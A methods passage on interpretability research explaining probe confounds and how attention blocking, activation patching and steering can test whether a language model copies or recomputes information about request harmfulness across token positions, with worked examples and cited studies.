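Görgen and colleagues describe a brain experiment in which a control of this kind exposed an error. A classifier could tell left from right button presses within two seconds of the press, although the blood signal it relied on should take about four seconds to respond. Each run contained 12 left presses and 3 right ones, and the researchers had averaged each kind before training. The averages for right presses were therefore noisier, and the classifier used this difference in spread. With 12 presses of each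 kind, no early effect survived statistical correction.

A linear classifier can score above chance even if two classes have the same mean, as long as their spreads differ. For example, averages of 3 measurements have twice the standard deviation of averages of 12. If both means are zero and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, a threshold at 1.4 puts 92% of the narrower class and 24% of the wider one on the correct side, which gives an accuracy of 58% although the AUROC is still 0.5. The same problem can affect probes on pooled activations if refusals are shorter than other replies, because each refusal's average then covers fewer tokens.

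When an experiment has no earlier position to test, the researcher can remove the signal and keep the labels. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* did this for a probe that identifies which of nine sentences the researchers had disturbed. Chance is 11.1%, but with no disturbance, the probe on the pretrained model scored 14.3% just after the list and 14.1% after another 256 tokens. With strong disturbances, it scored about 50% just after the list but only 14.3% to 14.8% at the longer distance. These distant scores show no detectable signal when compared with the undisturbed control, although comparing them with chance would suggest that some information had survived. The researchers could not explain the raised baseline and drew no conclusion about how pretraining changes the spread of the signal.

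Several of these confounds can occur in the same experiment, so a researcher may need more than one of the following controls.

| Confound | Symptom in the transfer matrix | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Words that go with the label | High scores wherever the words are available, often from the first layers | A text-only classifier on the same split, trained and tested on the same pair of positions; harmless texts with alarming words |
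| A correlated variable | High native and transfer scores that fall or invert on conflict cases | A crossed test set, scored separately in every cell |
| Balance lost when the data are split | Scores below 0.5, possibly on the diagonal too | The same analysis on design variables; cues balanced within every fold |
| A change of length, format or topic | High native scores and low transfer scores, as with re-encoding | The same token and wording at both positions, with one factor changed at a time |
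| A leak or coding error | Scores away from chance before the information has appeared | Positions before the information; the same labels with the signal removed |
| Averages over unequal numbers of tokens | Accuracy above chance although AUROC is near 0.5 | Equal numbers of tokens in both classes |

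## Interventions that test whether information was copied

Even with controls for wording, format and length, the scores in a transfer matrix don't show whether information about harmfulness was copied to the last template token or recomputed there, because both can produce the same matrix. To tell which happened, a researcher has to change something inside the model while it runs and measure what else changes.

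The interventions use many pairs of requests like the two about the neighbour's lock ("pick" and "fix"), with the question mark at position 11 and the last template token at position 16.

### Blocking attention to the early position

In every head, position 16 attends to position 11 with some weight. To block the connection, the researcher adds negative infinity to the attention score for position 11 before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that sum to one. The weight on position 11 becomes zero and the other weights increase. If a head gave position 11 a weight of 0.2, its other weights increase by a quarter. Because blocking position 11 also changes these other weights, the experiment needs a control that blocks an unrelated token.

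The researcher blocks attention from positions 12 to 16 to the question mark in every layer and scores the native probe at position 16 again. Then they restore the connection and block the same positions' attention to the words at positions 4 to 10. Position 11 can still attend to the words, so a finished summary can still reach the template tokens. These AUROC values are invented:

| Positions 12–16 cannot attend to | If the model copies from position 11 | If the model recomputes from the words |
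|---|---|---|
| (nothing blocked) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Question mark (11) | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Words (4–10) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| "user" (2), as a control | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Re-encoding doesn't change these predictions, because the native probe reads whatever direction position 16 uses. If the instruction probe worked at position 16 before the block and fails afterwards, the copy kept its direction. If the instruction probe was at chance all along while the native probe worked until the block, the model copied harmfulness and re-encoded it. Training a new probe on the blocked runs would check whether the information is gone, because blocking may disturb the activations enough to make the old probe fail without removing the information.

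Even the clear result in the "copies" column doesn't prove that position 16 copied harmfulness from position 11. The vector at position 11 also contains information about the words, so position 16 could copy "pick" from there and compute harmfulness itself. A refined test keeps the words blocked and opens the connection to position 11 only from the layer where harmfulness is fully computed there, say layer 15. If harmfulness is readable at position 16 immediately after that layer's attention block, the feed-forward blocks at position 16 cannot have computed it.

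Information can also travel through intermediate positions. If the researcher blocks only the connection from position 11 to position 16, position 13 can still attend to the question mark and pass the result on. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) blocked the answer position's attention to the question in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy on 250 yes/no pairs fell from 0.588 to 0.532 when the question came after the image, but did not fall when the question came before it. Blocking a random stretch of text of the same size made almost no difference in either case. They point out that the question's content can still reach the answer through the tokens in between, so the test measures only the direct connection.

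*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes information passing from a question to its answer through meaningless filler tokens placed between them. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler, and 3% to 4% with it. The filler received 13% to 18%, and the filler positions themselves attended to the question. Attention weights don't show what information passed along this path, so the paper also transplanted the stored states of filler positions between runs and found that the answer depended on their content. Template tokens also sit between a request and its reply, and could relay information in the same way.

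Blocking the indirect path can lead to a different misreading. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) stopped the tokens around a name from attending to it, but still let the position that had to write the name do so. The model had trouble copying the name exactly, and later positions attended to it less. The surrounding tokens apparently help later positions find the name. If harmfulness disappears from position 16 after a block between position 11 and positions 12 to 15, those tokens may have carried it, or they may only have helped position 16 attend to the question mark.

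The choice of layers to block also matters. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a vision-language model that writes a series of answers about panels in an image. Only 66.4% of answers survived when later tokens could not attend to the token that named a shape, compared with 100% when they could not attend to the token before it. In another blocking test, 96.9% of answers survived whether the block covered layers 0 to 24 or layers 20 to 35. Neither range was essential, so testing only one could have missed a connection that the model uses in both.

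Blocking attention can also change a model's answers while barely affecting probe accuracy. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, gave models from three families an instruction such as "Is the given text linguistically acceptable?", followed by a sample text. They trained separate probes to decode the correct judgement from the average activation over the sample's tokens and over the output tokens. When they blocked all later tokens' attention to the instruction, the share of correct answers fell by 58.0 percentage points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the sample and 3.0 points at the output. When they blocked only the sample tokens' attention to the instruction, the share of correct answers fell by 4.0 points.

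Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly control how a model expresses information it has already encoded. The result fits that view, but part of the 58-point drop may have occurred because the model stopped answering "yes" or "no". The block reduced accuracy from about 66% to roughly 8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so most replies were probably neither word. The experiment also doesn't test whether the judgement was copied from the sample to the output, because the output tokens could still attend to the sample throughout. A test of copying would block that attention instead.

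### Patching the early position and reading the later one

Activation patching replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. The researcher runs the model on the "pick" request and stores the vector at position 11 after layer 14. Then they run it on the "fix" request and overwrite the vector at the same position and layer with the stored one. The words in this run are still harmless, and the only sign of harm is in the patched vector. The native probe then scores position 16 in a later layer, and the two unpatched runs provide the scale:

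$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{fix}}}{s_{\text{pick}} - s_{\text{fix}}}$$

If the probe's score is −1.2 for "fix", 1.8 for "pick" and 0.9 after the patch, the patch has transferred 2.1/3, or 70%, of the difference.

If the model copies the information, the share should be large, and the instruction probe's score should also rise if the copy keeps its direction. If the model copies and re-encodes the information, the native probe's score should rise while the instruction probe's score hardly changes, or falls if the direction has reversed. If the model recomputes the information at position 16, neither score should change, because the word "fix" is still in the text and available at that position.

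Both probes have to be trained on unpatched runs. A new probe trained to recognize patched runs would be much weaker evidence, because a strong disturbance leaves a readable trace at later positions even when no attention head has learned to carry it there. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* demonstrates this in networks with random weights by disturbing one of nine sentences in a list. A probe newly trained on an untouched token identified the disturbed sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time another 256 tokens later. Without a disturbance, the scores were 11.5% and 10.9%.

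Freezing the probe does not entirely remove this problem, because frozen probes also worked to some extent on new numbered text in those networks. A network with the same architecture but random weights is therefore a useful control for patching. If the patch moves the score at position 16 as much in the random network as in the trained model, the effect is not evidence of a learned copying mechanism.

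The study also blocked later positions from attending to the disturbed sentence in the layers after the injection. The effect at those positions fell to exactly zero in both the trained network and the random ones. This had to happen because attention is the only connection between positions when the text is held fixed, so the result mainly confirms that the code was correct. In the lock example, combining this kind of block with the patch can be more informative. If the researcher blocks only position 16's attention to position 11, whatever share of the patch's effect remains must have travelled through positions 12 to 15.

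A patch can fail to detect copying if it is applied at the wrong layer. If the model has not finished computing harmfulness at position 11, the patched vector contains little of that information, and later layers will update it from the harmless words. If the patch is applied much later, attention has already moved information from the original vector to position 16. A single null result is therefore weak evidence against copying. The researcher should repeat the patch across layers, or overwrite position 11 in every layer up to a chosen depth.

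The patched run also combines a vector from the "pick" request with the words of the "fix" request, which no real prompt does. Patching only some coordinates makes such unnatural combinations even more likely. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple geometry. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). Replacing the second coordinate of the first vector with that of the other gives (0.8, 0.8), which is outside the circle, 1.13 from its centre. The model's reaction to such a vector may be no evidence of how it normally works.

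Researchers often patch only the component along one direction, because the full vector at position 11 encodes the word "pick" as well as harmfulness. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason, by acting through a dormant pathway that has no role in the original runs.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, c and d. The first, c, is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but no later component uses it. The second, d, is 0 for all requests, although a value of 1 would trigger a refusal. The harmful run is then at (1, 0) and the harmless run at (−1, 0). A researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on the answer and finds (1, 1)/√2. The two runs differ by √2 along this direction, so patching the harmful run's value into the harmless run adds (1, 1) and moves the harmless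 run to (0, 1). The model refuses because d is now 1, although it was 0 in both original runs.

Wu and colleagues have disputed how common this is in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds known pathways of this kind to a pretrained model so researchers can check whether their detection methods find them. A simpler safeguard is to measure how unusual the patched vector is. The library *reward-lens* (2026) computes its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average activation in units of the natural spread in each direction, and flags values above 2 by default. But ordinary activations in n dimensions have a distance of about √n, or 64 for 4,096 dimensions, so the threshold should come from held-out activations of unpatched runs.

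### Patching both positions and observing the answer

A probe at position 16 can show that information about harmfulness reached that position, but not that it affects the reply. To test whether it does, the researcher patches vectors from the "pick" run into the "fix" run and measures how much this raises the probability of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" as the first word. They patch position 11 alone, position 16 alone, and both together.

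If the model copies harmfulness to position 16 and uses the copy, patching either position 11 or position 16 alone should make a refusal more likely. Resetting position 16 to its original "fix" vector and blocking its attention to positions 11 to 15 in all later layers should cancel the effect of the patch at position 11. If the model recomputes harmfulness instead, only the patch at position 16 should have an effect. Re-encoding doesn't affect this test, because each patch replaces a whole vector with one from the same position. The patches at position 16 must stay in the middle layers, because replacing that vector near the end of the network changes the first word regardless of how the information got there.

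Laubrock used position-wise patching between a base model and its post-trained version to locate what post-training had changed. Each patch came from the other version processing the same prompt, so the method shows where the two versions differ, not what distinguishes one text from another. His probe transfer also compared the two versions rather than different token positions, and the probes lost little performance at the text but more at the last prompt position.

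In the Apertus model, answers about whether a human or an AI wrote a German text had a d' of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning (training on example dialogues) and −0.04 after it. Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's at layer 16 of 32. Replacing them at the text's tokens left d' at −0.11, while replacing them at the question and answer cue after the text raised it to 0.41. In OLMo 2, replacing activations at the text's tokens had no effect at any layer. In Apertus, those tokens carried part of the difference between the two models up to layer 12 and none from layer 14 on.

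The clearest sign of a handover between positions came from negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes at the last prompt position decoded their truth perfectly in both versions of OLMo 2, but the base model's answers used little of this information and fine-tuning largely repaired them. Patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model transferred these shares of the repair:

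| Layer | Tokens of the statement | Tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

From layer 20 on, patching the statement's tokens transferred nothing, and at that layer patching the last position alone transferred 89%. Copying would produce this order, but the result doesn't prove copying, because patching the tokens after the statement at layer 16 includes everything they have gathered in earlier layers, by whatever route. Laubrock makes the same point and notes that it would help to replace the statement's activations in all layers up to a given depth, which he did not do.

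The path also differed between models. In Apertus, the statement's tokens transferred at most 23%, while the tokens after it transferred 96% by layer 10. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% at layer 16. In Gemma 3 4B, the result depended on the direction of the patch. Patching the post-trained model's activations at the statement into the base model repaired at most 19% of the base model's deficit, but patching the base model's activations into the post-trained model almost completely undid the repair, lowering d' from 3.42 to 0.09. The statement's tokens were thus necessary for the repair but far from sufficient. A researcher patching the lock requests should likewise patch in both directions, from "pick" to "fix" and from "fix" to "pick".

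Some patched models had d' values outside the range of the two original models. When the Apertus base model received the fine-tuned model's activations after the text, its d' dropped to −0.42, well below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. Mixing the two models created an effect that neither had alone, so a share above 100% or below zero is a warning sign.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applies a finer version of the method to single attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke set a head's output to zero at every position, which made the correct answer less likely, then restored the original output at only the prompt's tokens or only the answer's tokens. For a head in the first layer of Qwen2.5 7B, restoring the output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the effect on time calculations, while restoring it at the answer's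 tokens reversed 6%. For a head in layer 23 that matters for arithmetic, restoring the output at the prompt's tokens reversed only 2%. The first-layer head therefore contributes mainly while the model processes the prompt, and the layer 23 head mainly while the model produces the answer.

Task information was readable from the first-layer head, and the head's activation could repair its own prompt, but Quirke could not use it to carry an operation to another prompt. When he patched the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 when the output came from another subtraction prompt, so the patch had moved something general about the prompts instead of the operation. In the lock example, the matching control is a patch from a second harmless request. If that patch makes a refusal as likely as the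 patch from "pick" does, the effect is unrelated to harmfulness.

None of the heads Quirke tested this way carried an operation cleanly, but he warns against concluding that no such state exists. The full set of controls covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. His positive control, a direction known to represent a task, raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The word "fix" may similarly override a patch at position 11, so a failed patch there is weaker evidence for recomputation than it seems.

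### Steering along the transferred direction

To steer the model instead of patching it, the researcher subtracts the mean harmless activation at position 11 from the mean harmful activation at the same position. They add the resulting vector at position 16 while the model processes the "fix" request and check whether a refusal becomes more likely. They repeat this with the direction learned at position 16 and with random directions of the same length.

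A researcher can steer the model by adding a learned direction at position 16. If both positions use the same direction for harmfulness, the directions learned at positions 11 and 16 should work about equally well. If the model re-encodes harmfulness, the direction from position 11 should have little effect, while the one from position 16 should work. This test can't distinguish copying from recomputation, because the researcher puts the information at position 16 directly. Steering can help distinguish them only if the researcher adds the direction at position 11 and reads position 16 with the probe trained there. The predictions are then the same as for patching, but the researcher can also vary the strength of the intervention.

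A direction can make refusals more likely without representing harmfulness, so Zhao and colleagues had to add a question about harm to their prompts. The type of direction also matters, because probe weights serve partly to cancel noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) builds its directions from class means instead.

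The size of the step should suit the position where it is applied. Laubrock measured steps in within-class standard deviations of the activations along the steering direction, and recorded how many of the shifted texts stayed within the observed range. He compared each direction with 50 random ones, drawn from the subspace in which the activations vary most, and with 50 differences between random halves of the data. On negated statements, steering along the truth direction at the answer position moved the fine-tuned models' answers towards the correct one more than the controls did. In the base models, the effect was indistinguishable from that of the controls. He treats the steering result only as a consistency check because, in the fine-tuned models, the truth direction coincided with the direction along which their answers varied, so steering along one also steered along the other.

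Mehrafarin and Konstas moved activations between both prompts and token positions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 tasks, once with an instruction to reason step by step (a chain of thought) and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then replaced the activation at the last token of the answer-only prompt with the activation at each token of the written reasoning in turn, at the same late layer. These patches led to the correct answer 17% of the time in Llama and 28% of the time in Qwen.

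For each question, they averaged the activations whose patches had succeeded (c⁺) and those whose patches had failed (c⁻), and formed the direction c⁺ − 0.5c⁻. Before the model generated anything, they rotated the last activation of the direct prompt onto this direction and kept its length, which avoids the unnatural sizes that adding a vector can cause. The table gives the average accuracy in percent:

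| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46 | 52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to the mean of the failed activations | 9 | 16 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to the task's average direction | 46 | 50 |

The rotated prompts needed about 19 generated tokens, compared with 197 and 245 for written reasoning. So the late layers can use a state from the middle of a response at the end of a prompt, which suggests that the two positions have compatible codes in those layers.

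However, the 85% accuracy should be discounted somewhat because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which patches had succeeded. Each question's direction therefore already contains information about its answer. On a yes/no question, any activation that pushes the model towards the right word counts as a success, whatever the reason. On a causal judgement task where Qwen scored 56% directly and 55% with reasoning, the directions raised its score to 86%. On school mathematics problems, the models wrote out short calculations, so in some tasks the directions do more than supply an answer. But neither the task's average direction nor a model trained to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt improved accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the direct prompt already held the solution, or that the model would have copied it there unaided.

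### Choosing the next intervention

In this table, A is the earlier position and B is the later one. The conclusions assume that the probes passed the controls for wording and correlated variables, and that the interventions cover enough layers and include, for comparison, an unrelated token or request.

| Pattern in the transfer matrix | Next intervention | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| High native scores and high transfer from A to B | Block all later positions' attention to A, then to the source words; patch A and read B with both probes | Copied in the same form if B depends on A and the patch moves both probes; recomputed along the same direction if B depends only on the words |
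| High native scores, transfer from A to B near chance | Patch A and read B with both probes | Copied and re-encoded if only B's probe responds; if neither responds, test for recomputation by blocking the words |
| High native scores, transfer from A to B below 0.5 | Patch A and compare the signs of the two probes' changes | Copied with the direction reversed if B's score rises and A's falls |
| Transfer better in one direction than in the other | Compare with the native scores first; then steer at B along A's direction and along the part of B's direction perpendicular to it | A shared part and an added part both affect the answer if both steps beat random directions; the route stays open |
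| High native score at A, chance at B | Patch A and observe the answer | The model uses information from A without a linear code at B if the answer changes; if it doesn't, the information may still be available to later tokens |
| High transfer in a random-weight network too | Patch A in both networks and compare the effects at B | Only an effect beyond that of the random network is evidence of learned copying |
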